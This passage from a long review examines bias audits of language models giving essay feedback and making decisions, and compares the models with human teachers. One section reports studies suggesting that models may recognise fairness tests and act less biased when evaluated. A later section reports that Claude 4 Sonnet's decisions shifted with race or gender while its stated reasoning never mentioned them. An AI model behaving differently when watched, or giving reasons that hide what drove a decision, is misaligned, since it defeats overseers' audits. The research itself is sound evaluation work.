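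*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found gaps between African American English and standard English in all 19 models it tested. It suggests that dialect and names can give different results because developers may have corrected, or even overcorrected, the bias that is easy to spot, such as a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily on the same text. A bias against a dialect is harder to notice.

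Models differ in how strongly they associate names with social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what social status they associated with the names used in its audit. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while a Qwen model rated none that way. No model rated any White name as lower status. The same pair of names can therefore test for race in one model and for a mixture of race and class in another.

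The age a name suggests can also complicate audits. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models that run on a user's own computer to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. In 300,000 answers, gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. Filling in a blank is very different from teaching, but the result shows why researchers should match names for age before attributing a difference to race.

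### Rating one person or ranking several

The form of the question can also change the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Names in the appeals suggested the claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models rated some appeals one at a time, from 1 to 5, and ranked others side by side.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below White claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions lower, which could be chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. The difference clearly reversed direction only for Asian claimants, and the effects were small in both formats.

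Lukk argues that differences in format could explain why earlier audits disagreed. In one study he cites, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates but gave them lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients are most urgent). They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. The 36 comparisons mentioned earlier covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each field and format, and none was significant after correction.

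Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals on the same five models. The results pointed in the same direction as Lukk's, but the margins of error were too wide to confirm either effect. The reversal may come from something about charitable appeals or from how the ranking works. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and they note that some of the earlier effect may come from forcing models to put similar people in order. Being listed first also gained an applicant 0.11 positions, more than Asian claimants lost in Lukk's rankings.

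Neither study tested student feedback. Rating is closer to commenting on one essay, while ranking is closer to choosing students for a gifted program, so a chatbot found to be fair in one task may be unfair in the other.

Audits can also disagree about which model is fairest. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten methods to ten leading models. The methods that could distinguish between models generally detected bias, but they disagreed on which model had the most. For bias by social class, their agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance alone could produce up to 0.29. A school therefore can't safely choose a chatbot just because it came first in a single audit.

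### Ruling out a gap

When an audit finds no significant difference, there may be no gap, or the audit may be too small or too crude to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran used two methods to tell these possibilities apart.

First, they added artificial gaps of known size to their triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. So the analysis could reliably detect large gaps, but it might miss gaps as small as the ones Lukk reported.

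The second was an equivalence test. An ordinary test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, whereas an equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap large enough to matter:

1. Choose a margin, which is the smallest gap that would matter. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran chose 0.067 positions, the size of Lukk's result for Asian claimants.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the real gap. For Black and White job applicants, the estimate was 0.008 positions and the interval ran from about −0.04 to 0.05.
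3. Check whether the whole interval lies between −0.067 and 0.067. It does, so the data rule out a gap as large as the margin.

The researchers disclose that they reached this result by collecting another 3,000 rankings after seeing that their original interval extended to 0.174 positions. In lending and triage, they could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a gap of 0.067 remains possible in both.

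In addition, the hiring test compared Black and White applicants, although its margin came from a result about Asian claimants. It therefore doesn't show that Asian applicants avoid the penalty that Lukk found.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* shows how much the choice of outcome matters. It used both stated identity and names, and in its larger study none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Every difference in the models' pain severity ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. But its first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. The lack of significant differences is therefore reassuring about the severity ratings but much weaker evidence about the opioid recommendations.

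### When a prompt looks like a test

A model might treat people more equally in an obvious fairness test than in ordinary use. Lukk found a pattern that fits this when models divided $10,000 among several claimants. When their appeals differed only in the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. When the appeals also described different situations, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and that between men and women from $25 to $102.

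Lukk suggests that the models may have detected a test, or that the prompts may have resembled bias tests in their training data. He also points out that equal shares are the right answer when the appeals are otherwise identical.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results give some support to this last explanation. Their models gave tied ranks to all applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name. But they did the same for all applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

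To check directly whether each model recognized that it was being tested, the researchers showed it a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list of possible purposes that included testing for fairness or bias. In the other, it answered in its own words.

| Request | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Called it a fairness or bias test in its own words |
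|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| One application | 50% | 0% |

Asking models to choose from a list gave misleading results, because they labeled 74% of the comparisons with no racial contrast a fairness test. Answers in their own words are better evidence, although the researchers scored them with a simple keyword rule. Without a list, no model described an application shown on its own as a fairness test, and most feedback audits also send one essay at a time. However, the study signaled race only through names, and a sentence such as "The student is Black" might make the purpose more obvious.

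*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, bias fell greatly in almost all the models they tested. But they measured bias towards the models' own values, and the effect on racial or gender bias could be different.

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about people with physical features such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probability of "he," "she" and "they." Some versions of the prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as bias tests often do. On average, changing the version shifted about half the probability from one pronoun to another, usually away from "he" and towards "they."

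This shows that an audit's wording can affect what it measures. Some of the shift is unsurprising, since asking for "the gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is a different question from asking for "the word." The result doesn't show that the models detected the test, and Gao and Kreiss don't claim that they did.

Explicit tests can also miss associations that appear in other tasks. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. When questions from BBQ gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the models lists of words and asked them to pair each word with one of two groups.

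In one example, GPT-4 paired 14 school subjects with "boy" or "girl." Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were in science and mathematics. Bai and colleagues calculate the bias as:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A balanced list scores 0, a list that completely follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that completely reverses it scores −1. Across the eight models, average scores showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

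This task makes stereotypes hard to avoid, because the model has to pair every word with a group and has no other information. So the researchers also asked for decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. These decisions were also biased, but less strongly. GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science and 100% of the time that they should study the humanities.

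Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4's word pairings predicted its decisions, but they asked for both in the same prompt, so the pairings may have influenced the decisions that followed. The models are also old, so the results mainly show that passing an explicit bias test isn't enough to show that a model is unbiased.

### Noise, false alarms and very large samples

Many audits count how often an answer changes when the student's or patient's identity changes. This count can be misleading because a model's answers also vary between identical runs. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in a medical AI system by running 16 invented cases ten times each. The system's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

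It might seem that an audit can subtract this rate and treat the rest as bias, but the remainder greatly understates the gap. Suppose a model asks for better evidence in 50% of its comments on an essay with one name and in 40% of its comments on the same essay with another. A researcher who takes one comment under each name will find that they differ on this point half the time:

(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.50

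Two comments under the *same* name will differ almost as often as two under different names. The rate is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 for the first name and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the second, or 0.49 on average. A gap of ten percentage points therefore raises the rate of changed answers by only one percentage point. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this increase always equals the square of the gap, here 0.1² = 0.01.

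So an audit can miss a real bias if it only checks whether more answers change than usual. The direction of the changes is more informative. In this example, 30% of the pairs include a request for evidence only under the first name, and 20% only under the second. With enough essays, that difference is easy to detect.

Multiple comparisons cause a different problem, the false alarms described earlier. With 36 independent tests and no real differences, the expected number of false alarms is 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. A researcher who ran all 36 tests and reported only the striking results could easily publish a bias that doesn't exist.

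Vohra and Ravikiran corrected their results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. In lending, for example, Black applicants' ratings were 0.045 points higher than White applicants'. The reported margin of error implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would look convincing in a study with one comparison, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

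A correction can also hide a small real effect. Black applicants' ratings were slightly higher in all three fields, and the gap in hiring was about half the size of Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that there may be a small, consistent advantage in ratings. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was clear enough to establish by itself, but this doesn't show that all 36 were zero.

Very large samples can make a trivial gap look important. One of Tonneau and colleagues' analyses covers 4.55 million of Llama's answers about health. After adjustment for reading level and the model's guess about race, a cue that the user was Black raised the chance of a yes by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra yes in every 260 answers. An appendix table marks this gap as highly statistically significant, although the main table shows the same estimate without marking it as significant. The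 answers also came from only 4,440 questions, so they aren't 4.55 million independent pieces of evidence.

### What a sound audit of student feedback would include

*Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (Baldwin, 2025) describes a useful test design from education, in which a teacher asks which of two students should get a math award. The prompt lists 20 fourth-grade questions with both students' answers and scores. The students' total scores are always equal, but unless both are perfect, the students get different questions right, so there is some basis for a choice.

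Baldwin used each pair of answer sheets four times, swapping which student had which sheet and whose name came first, so neither a stronger-looking sheet nor being listed first could favor one group overall. He signaled race only through names because when the prompt stated race, GPT-3.5 was less likely to choose a winner and more likely to comment that race was irrelevant.

| Model | Chose the student with a Black name | Chose the student with a White name | Made no choice |
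|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,061 | 535 | 404 |
| GPT-4 | 291 | 276 | 1,433 |

GPT-3.5 chose students with Black names about twice as often. When Baldwin asked it to explain a choice, it withdrew the choice more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 chose students with Black names 51.3% of the time, which is not a significant preference. But it made only 567 choices, so the margin of error is about four percentage points, and a modest preference in either direction is still possible.

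The names are a weakness. All ten were female, and GPT-4 itself described Linda and Susan as most popular in the mid-20th century, which makes them unusual names for a fourth-grader. Choosing a winner is also very different from writing comments. But researchers could keep Baldwin's balanced design and use it to study feedback on real essays. A sound audit would:

- Pair every essay with every label and include a version with no label. Vohra and Ravikiran show what can go wrong otherwise. In one of their side tests, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points, but the names had landed on weaker applications. The gap almost disappeared when they compared the same applications.
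- Use several kinds of cue, including stated identity, names and dialect, and report each one separately. Each group needs many names, and people should check what those names suggest about race, class and age. Facchini's audit of startup investment, for instance, used only three names per gender in each group and had no such check.
- Choose a few outcomes in advance that matter to students, such as whether a comment asks for a substantial change to the argument, whether it is accurate and whether the model refuses to help.
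- Send each prompt several times, and report how much the comments vary when nothing changes.
- Test each model with the settings and instructions that schools use. In the pain audit, the share of replies giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings.
- Plant some known differences to check that the analysis can find them, and set a margin for the smallest gap that would matter.

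The margin largely determines how big the audit must be. Suppose half of a model's comments ask for a substantial change to the argument, and researchers want to rule out a gap of five percentage points between two labels. To have an 80% chance of doing so when there is no real gap, they need this many comments under each label:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,700

Here 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and 1.282 from the 80% chance of success. The Stanford study's 600 essays would be enough if researchers ran each one three times under each label and the label's effect was similar from essay to essay. Ruling out a gap of two points would take more than six times as many comments.

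## Comparison with human teachers, and whether the differences harm students

Psychologists found positive feedback bias and feedback withholding in people long before anyone looked for them in chatbots. Tan and colleagues think language models reproduce both because they are trained on human-written text. Teachers are the natural comparison because a biased chatbot does less harm if it replaces an equally biased teacher.

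### Comments on essays

In *Feedback to minorities*, Harber (1998) asked White undergraduates to comment on an essay by a fellow student. They were less critical when they believed the writer was Black. In *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*, Harber, Gorman and colleagues (2012) then tested teachers, 113 White teachers from two school districts in the New York area, according to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* The teachers all read the same badly written essay, supposedly by a Black, Latino or White student, and expected the student to receive their comments.

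The teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Latino. Only teachers who lacked support from colleagues and administrators did the same when they thought the student was Black. The result for Black students is less certain because there were only about 38 teachers per label and the analysis also accounted for how much support each teacher had.

Harber's earlier studies combined praise and criticism into one score, so they couldn't show whether Black students got more praise, less criticism or both. Croft (2011), in *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, measured the two separately. In two experiments, Canadian undergraduates read mediocre essays. They believed that local high school students had written the essays and would see their feedback. They highlighted good passages in yellow and weak ones in blue, and Croft measured each color in centimeters.

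In the first experiment, 52 White participants treated Indigenous and White writers alike on average. In the second, 62 White and Asian participants marked about a quarter less text as weak when they thought the writer was Black (35.0 cm) than when they thought the writer was White (46.5 cm). The amount of praise and the scores did not differ significantly.

The bias was strongest among people who said they avoided prejudice because of what others might think, rather than because of their own values. *The feedback withholding bias* (Croft and Schmader, 2012) reports that these participants also gave minority writers higher grades. None of the participants were teachers, but the study measured the criticism itself, which is an advantage over the Stanford study's word counts.

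### Grades that the student never sees

Teachers can also be harder on Black students. For *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) asked 1,549 US teachers to rate a second-grader's account of his weekend. The boy calls his brother Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. About 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at or above grade level, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version (Quinn, *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Education Next).

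The teachers then rated the same text with a rubric that covered only how well the writer recounts an event. This time there was no gap, and about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings.

The original gap of 4.7 percentage points is uncertain despite the large sample. If half of the teachers saw each version, the margin of error is also about 4.7 points. The rubric result has a similar margin, so it doesn't rule out a gap of three or four points. The rubric also had four levels instead of seven, which Quinn acknowledges may have affected the result.

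Croft suggests that some experiments find harsh treatment and others find leniency because the evaluators expect different readers. In the studies with harsh ratings, evaluators usually think that only the researcher will see their ratings. When they expect the student to read their comments, they are kinder. A Black student might therefore get a lower mark in the teacher's records and softer comments on the essay. Researchers could check whether models do the same by telling the models who will read the reply.

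### Gender, ability and effort

In *Well done (for someone of your gender)!*, Schuster, Narciss and Bilz (2021) ran three experiments in which a total of 674 trainee teachers graded math and German tests supposedly taken by boys or girls. Those who believed the usual stereotypes, that girls are weaker in math and boys in German, gave the supposedly weaker gender better grades. This may be because someone who expects little of girls in math finds an average result impressive for a girl. In two of the experiments, the supposedly weaker gender also got more detailed feedback.

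Human teachers' comments also differ by gender. Charousset and Monnet (2022) studied five years of comments by French high school math teachers. Among equally able students, the teachers encouraged girls' efforts and praised their behavior. They praised boys for their intellect but criticized them for being unruly. GPT-4o mini's feedback on essays was similar in one respect, in that it praised Emily more for enthusiasm and John more for technical skill.

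In 2026, Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian published an experiment with 963 US elementary and middle school teachers. Pedro (2026), in *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?*, describes how the teachers commented on students' math work. The researchers kept the work the same but varied the race and gender of the student in the accompanying photograph. They told half of the teachers to emphasize their high standards and make clear that the student could meet them.

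| Content of the feedback | Usual instructions | High-expectations instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both a strength and something to improve | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| Praise of the student's math ability | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criticism of the student's math ability | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Criticism of the student's effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The instruction made comments more specific, as Evaristo (2026) also reports for the University of Southern California in *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to*. But it also increased criticism of the students themselves, which the researchers had not asked for. Criticism of math ability rose for both White and Black girls. Criticism of effort rose significantly for every group except White boys.

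These differences are small. A statistically significant rise in one group but not in another also doesn't show that the two groups differ, because the second group's rise may have just missed the threshold. *Written Feedback as a Window into Teachers' Mindset Beliefs in Elementary Mathematics* analyzed 541 teachers' comments alongside varied photographs and also found only subtle differences by identity.

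Pedro argues that the instruction left teachers room for interpretation. The same was true of the Stanford prompt's request to address "the student's needs."

### How models compare

Few studies have tested teachers and models in the same way. The ETS comparison with expert graders and the later Stanford comparison with experienced teachers did not vary the student's identity. Experiments on teachers are also much smaller than those on models. It is therefore easier to compare the kinds of bias than their size.

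The clearest similarity is that the Black label seems to have made models less critical, as it did Croft's participants and some of Harber's teachers. Croft notes that in Harber's research the leniency affected comments on content, which require judgment, but not corrections of mechanics. The Stanford models, by contrast, also used words about spelling and grammar less often under the Black label than under the White one.

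Teachers and models differed more in how they responded to Hispanic students. The teachers in Harber's study were lenient towards these students, while the models in the Stanford study focused more on their English. A brother's name was enough to shift teachers' ratings in Quinn's study, but names alone had small and inconsistent effects on the models' feedback.

People and models may also respond differently to evidence about a student. Croft describes a 1983 experiment in which Darley and Gross showed people a video of a girl in a rich or a poor neighborhood. Those who saw nothing else rated her ability about the same in either neighborhood. Those who also saw her get mixed results on a test rated her lower if she seemed poor. People may be reluctant to judge a child by background alone but may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit a stereotype. In the counseling study, by contrast, the models'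 income gap was widest when they had only a label and shrank when they had a school record.

People and chatbots could produce similar results for different reasons. Croft's participants seem to have withheld criticism to avoid looking prejudiced. A model has no reputation to protect, but it could have learned from the comments of people who do. Tan and Phalen told Fox News that they could only speculate about the cause because companies keep their training methods private. They said one possibility is that efforts to reduce bias may have introduced some of the positive stereotypes.

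### What students might lose

Students who get praise instead of criticism for years may fall behind classmates whose teachers asked more of them. Harber believes this could help explain the gap in school performance between minority and White students.

Praise, help and consolation can also signal that a teacher expects little, according to a review by Brummelman and colleagues that Pedro (2026) summarizes in *Low expectations don't always sound like low expectations*. The review concerns social class and proposes a theory rather than reporting a new experiment. The psychologist David Yeager made a similar point about race in UT Austin's *African American Students May Improve Grades if Teachers Convey High Standards* (2013), saying that putting praise before criticism may seem patronizing, especially when a White teacher praises a Black student.

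The experiments by Harber, Croft and Quinn measured evaluators' comments or scores, but not what students did next. The best evidence on how students respond comes from research on "wise feedback," in which a teacher criticizes the work while expressing high standards and confidence that the student can meet them.

In *The mentor's dilemma* (1999), Cohen, Steele and Ross gave Black and White undergraduates detailed, mostly negative comments on essays they had written. Some students got only the criticism, some also got general praise, and others got "wise feedback", which added to the criticism a mention of high standards and an expression of confidence that the student could meet them. According to *Wise feedback*, a summary of this research, criticism alone made Black students less motivated than White students and more likely to think the reviewer was biased. With wise feedback, Black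 students responded as positively as White students. Wise feedback worked better than adding praise or mentioning high standards without expressing confidence.

This experiment supports part of the case against the models. The most effective feedback kept the criticism, and praise was not the best way to make that criticism acceptable. But every group got critical comments, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when criticism is missing. It also suggests that some Black students could be discouraged by the blunt feedback that models wrote when the student was labeled White.

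*Breaking the cycle of mistrust* (Yeager et al., 2014) tested wise feedback in schools. In the first study, 44 seventh-graders, half Black and half White, wrote about a personal hero. Their teachers criticized the essays, and some students also got a one-sentence note expressing high standards and confidence that they could meet them. The note made students more likely to submit a revision. In a second study, it improved students' final drafts. The effects were generally stronger for Black students, particularly those who trusted their school least.

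The first study had 22 Black students, so each group can have had only about 11, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* describes a later test with 94 undergraduates that did not reproduce the benefit. Those students already trusted their institution, so the note may have done little to increase that trust. This result is therefore compatible with Yeager's results for mistrustful students, but it also means a reassuring sentence won't help everyone.

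Students may not welcome the feedback that would help them most. Ramirez (2026) asked college students how an instructor should respond to a disappointing exam grade. The students rated personal affirmation as most effective and advice on solving the problem as least effective. Ramirez measured preferences, not learning, so the result doesn't conflict with the case for criticism. But it suggests that students' good ratings of a chatbot's feedback are weak evidence that the feedback is helping them.

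### Whether White and male students got the worse deal

Fox News summarized the Stanford study as showing that AI gave "more praise and positive feedback" to Black students' essays. On this reading, White students and boys are at a disadvantage because they got colder comments for the same work. This concern deserves to be taken seriously because encouragement is valuable, and race is no reason to give a student less of it.

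The study can't show which students were worse off, because word counts don't measure the quality of the criticism. White students had the advantage if the criticism was accurate and students used it, but not if it was discouraging or trivial. The answer may differ from student to student.

Tan and Phalen replied to Fox News that positive feedback isn't necessarily high-quality. They also pointed out that feedback for English learners was "intensely negative and corrective," so the models weren't simply kinder to disadvantaged students. White students who get only a list of faults may also be missing something useful. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, wise feedback made students of both races identify more strongly with writing skills and related careers.

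### Whether tailoring is good teaching

Many educators believe that acknowledging students' identities and experiences engages them more, as The Hechinger Report noted in its coverage of the study. Tan and colleagues cite surveys in which teachers wanted AI tools to respond to students' culture. Tan and Phalen told Fox News that they didn't want identical feedback for everyone, because good teaching responds to "students' skills, needs, and experiences."

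The models had no information about the students' experiences beyond what was in the essays. When the student was labeled Asian, the larger Llama model suggested drawing on "this cultural perspective" to argue that community service takes time from academic work. When the label was Hispanic, GPT-4o suggested family responsibilities as an example of other things the student might have to do. A teacher who knew that a student looked after younger siblings might reasonably suggest that example, but GPT-4o based it on an ethnic label, and the student was supposed to be making her own case in the essay.

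Even labels about learning needs are too broad to show what a particular student should work on. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she would never judge writing ability by motivation, because motivation can change with the task or topic. Defensible tailoring starts from the student's work and goals. It can include culture if the student has brought it up or the teacher knows it matters to them.

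Larry Berger, who runs the education company Amplify, told Sparks that writing is especially sensitive because students who share their ideas are also asking whether they are good writers. A culturally clumsy comment could therefore hurt them more than a wrong hint in algebra. That seems likely, but it is Berger's opinion, not a finding about students who received such comments.

### Whether differences this small matter

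The strongest reason to doubt serious harm is that the effects are small. Even the Black label changed the average comment only slightly, and one slightly warmer comment is unlikely to make a student a worse writer.

But the number of changed words is a poor guide to the effect on students. Yeager's one-sentence note affected whether students revised their essays, and its content and the student's trust in the teacher mattered more than its length. A single missing comment could also matter if it was the one that identified the main problem with an argument.

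Small differences could also add up. Suppose a label removes one request for better evidence from every 20 comments. A student who gets ten comments on each of 15 essays a year would miss seven or eight of these requests. That would hardly matter to someone who still got 60, but it would matter a lot to someone who got only five. The Stanford study didn't count these requests, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

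### Following the students

The Stanford study, the word-swap study by Du and colleagues and the EduFair-Bench tutoring study did not measure how real students revised their work or what they learned, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the differences harm students.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a large undergraduate course in which AI-assisted feedback led to better revisions. The trial did not vary student identity. The paper notes that only a handful of studies of AI feedback have shown improvements in student outcomes. If feedback can improve revisions, biased feedback could plausibly make them worse for some students.

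A similar trial could randomly assign students to get feedback from a model that knows their background or one that doesn't, then have independent graders compare their revisions without seeing who wrote them. If 60% of Black students improved their argument after ordinary feedback, but only 50% did when the model knew their race, the trial would need nearly 400 Black students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many. Researchers would also need a later essay written without help, because students can follow a suggestion once without learning to do it themselves.

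## Ways to reduce the differences

A teacher, a software company and the company that trained the model can each change how a chatbot gives feedback on a student's essay. The easiest change is to leave the student's identity out of the prompt.

### Leaving identity out

Leaving a demographic label out of the prompt removes the label's effect. For example, deleting "The student is Black / African American" from the Stanford prompt turns it back into the control prompt. Software connected to school records can do the same by withholding names and demographic fields from the model.

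The student's own material still contains clues to gender. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy and replaced names, pronouns, titles, gendered job titles and family words such as "daughter" with neutral wording. Given one woman's and one man's application chosen at random, a statistical model correctly identified which was which 99.6% of the time before these changes and 81.3% of the time after them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

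An application includes a résumé, transcripts, letters and several essays, so it reveals more about the applicant than a short argument about driverless cars. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o school essays, it rarely offered a guess about the writer's gender but nearly always offered one about the writer's first language.

Some clues about a student can't be removed without changing the work. Du and colleagues changed the feedback by swapping words such as "he" and "she" inside essays. A tool could replace both with "they," but its comments would then refer to an essay the student didn't write. Dialect is harder to remove, because translating it into standard English would also remove the phrasing the teacher wants comments on. Removing clues therefore works well for names, labels and records, but poorly for dialect and language background.

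Teachers can replace the description of the student with facts about the work. In the counseling study, labels changed the answers less when the prompt included a school record. For an essay, the equivalent might be the grading criteria, the goal of the assignment and a note that the last draft made three claims without evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this for essay feedback, but it gives the model something relevant to adapt to.

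A fact about a person can also be a cue to their race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line naming a college's alumni group to anonymous résumés. Models favored candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Mentioning a club or a neighborhood in a student's prompt could have a similar effect.

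### Telling the model to ignore identity

If the identity has to stay in the prompt, the obvious alternative is to tell the model to ignore it. This looked promising in 2023, when Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They asked it 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Without extra instructions, Claude favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and disfavored people over 60.

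One of the most effective instructions told the model that the full profile appeared only because of "a technical quirk in our system" and that using protected characteristics was illegal. It then told the model to decide as if it had seen a version without them.

The researchers measured gaps in log-odds, as the Stanford team did with words. If the comparison group gets a yes 50% of the time, a gap of 1 means the other group gets one 73% of the time. The two best instructions left an average gap of about 0.15, or 54% compared with 50%. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model hadn't started giving everyone the same answer.

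Each of those questions was about a paragraph long. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, one of them from Tamkin and colleagues, on résumé screening. In a simple version of the task, the racial gap in interview rates stayed under two percentage points in four open models. The researchers then kept the instructions and added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points. All the models favored Black candidates over White ones, even after the researchers cut the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

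Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A teacher therefore can't rule out bias by asking a chatbot to explain its answer. School products add lesson materials and long instructions to the student's work, so their prompts probably resemble the realistic test more than the simple one.

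*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found that instructions meant to reduce bias failed worse in university admissions. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black names. Telling it not to discriminate raised its bias score from 13.5 to 19.6, on a scale with a maximum of 50. Telling it to disregard affirmative action brought the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Llama 3.2 3B accepted almost everyone under several of the instructions. Both models are very small, and Gemma was already following instructions poorly, admitting 55% of applicants to universities that the prompt described as taking 1%.

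*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares the answers models give when a prompt states a person's race and gender with the answers they give when it omits both. The table shows the average distance between the two, in log-odds, over 65 yes-or-no decisions.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
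| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions mostly narrowed the average gaps between groups, although both models still favored Black people. But every instruction moved the individual answers further from the ones the models gave when they really didn't know. (Log-odds can exaggerate this. Going from 99% sure to 99.98% sure is a change of about 3.9, and the answer is still yes.)

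Letting the model send the question to a fresh copy of itself, with race and gender removed, did work. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, both models usually adopted it, and no significant gap between groups remained. When using the copy was optional, the models used it in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen often left revealing pronouns in the question. So the software, not the model, should remove race and gender. A teacher can do this by opening a new chat, with memory off, that contains only the assignment, the criteria and the essay.

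Short fairness instructions still help somewhat with newer models. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to its prompts. This usually reduced bias, but it increased bias for one model, GLM 5.1, when the questions were in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Gemini 3 Flash had the least bias with or without the sentence.

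A rubric in the prompt is another kind of instruction. The models that Jadhav and colleagues tested penalized informal essays despite a scoring guide and instructions not to. The researchers conclude that such instructions fail, but they didn't test the models without the guide and instructions, so we can't tell whether these reduced the penalty. Separate marks for argument and conventions may help more, as the small test of GPT-5.2 suggested.

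### Changing the model

Companies can also reduce the bias through training. OpenAI's post-training made the effect of names roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. But Zhao and colleagues found that extra training in how to teach mostly shifted the gaps in tutoring rather than closing them.

Scoring systems can learn bias when few of the top-scoring answers in their training data come from English learners, because they learn to associate high scores with the phrasing of fluent speakers. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes creating more examples by putting the scientific content of fluent speakers' strong answers into sentence patterns from English learners' real answers. On data from the California Science Test, this reduced the underscoring of strong English learners and kept overall performance steady. According to the subtitle of *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), reducing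 one bias can worsen others, so a company that fixes a gap for English learners should then recheck for gender and race gaps.

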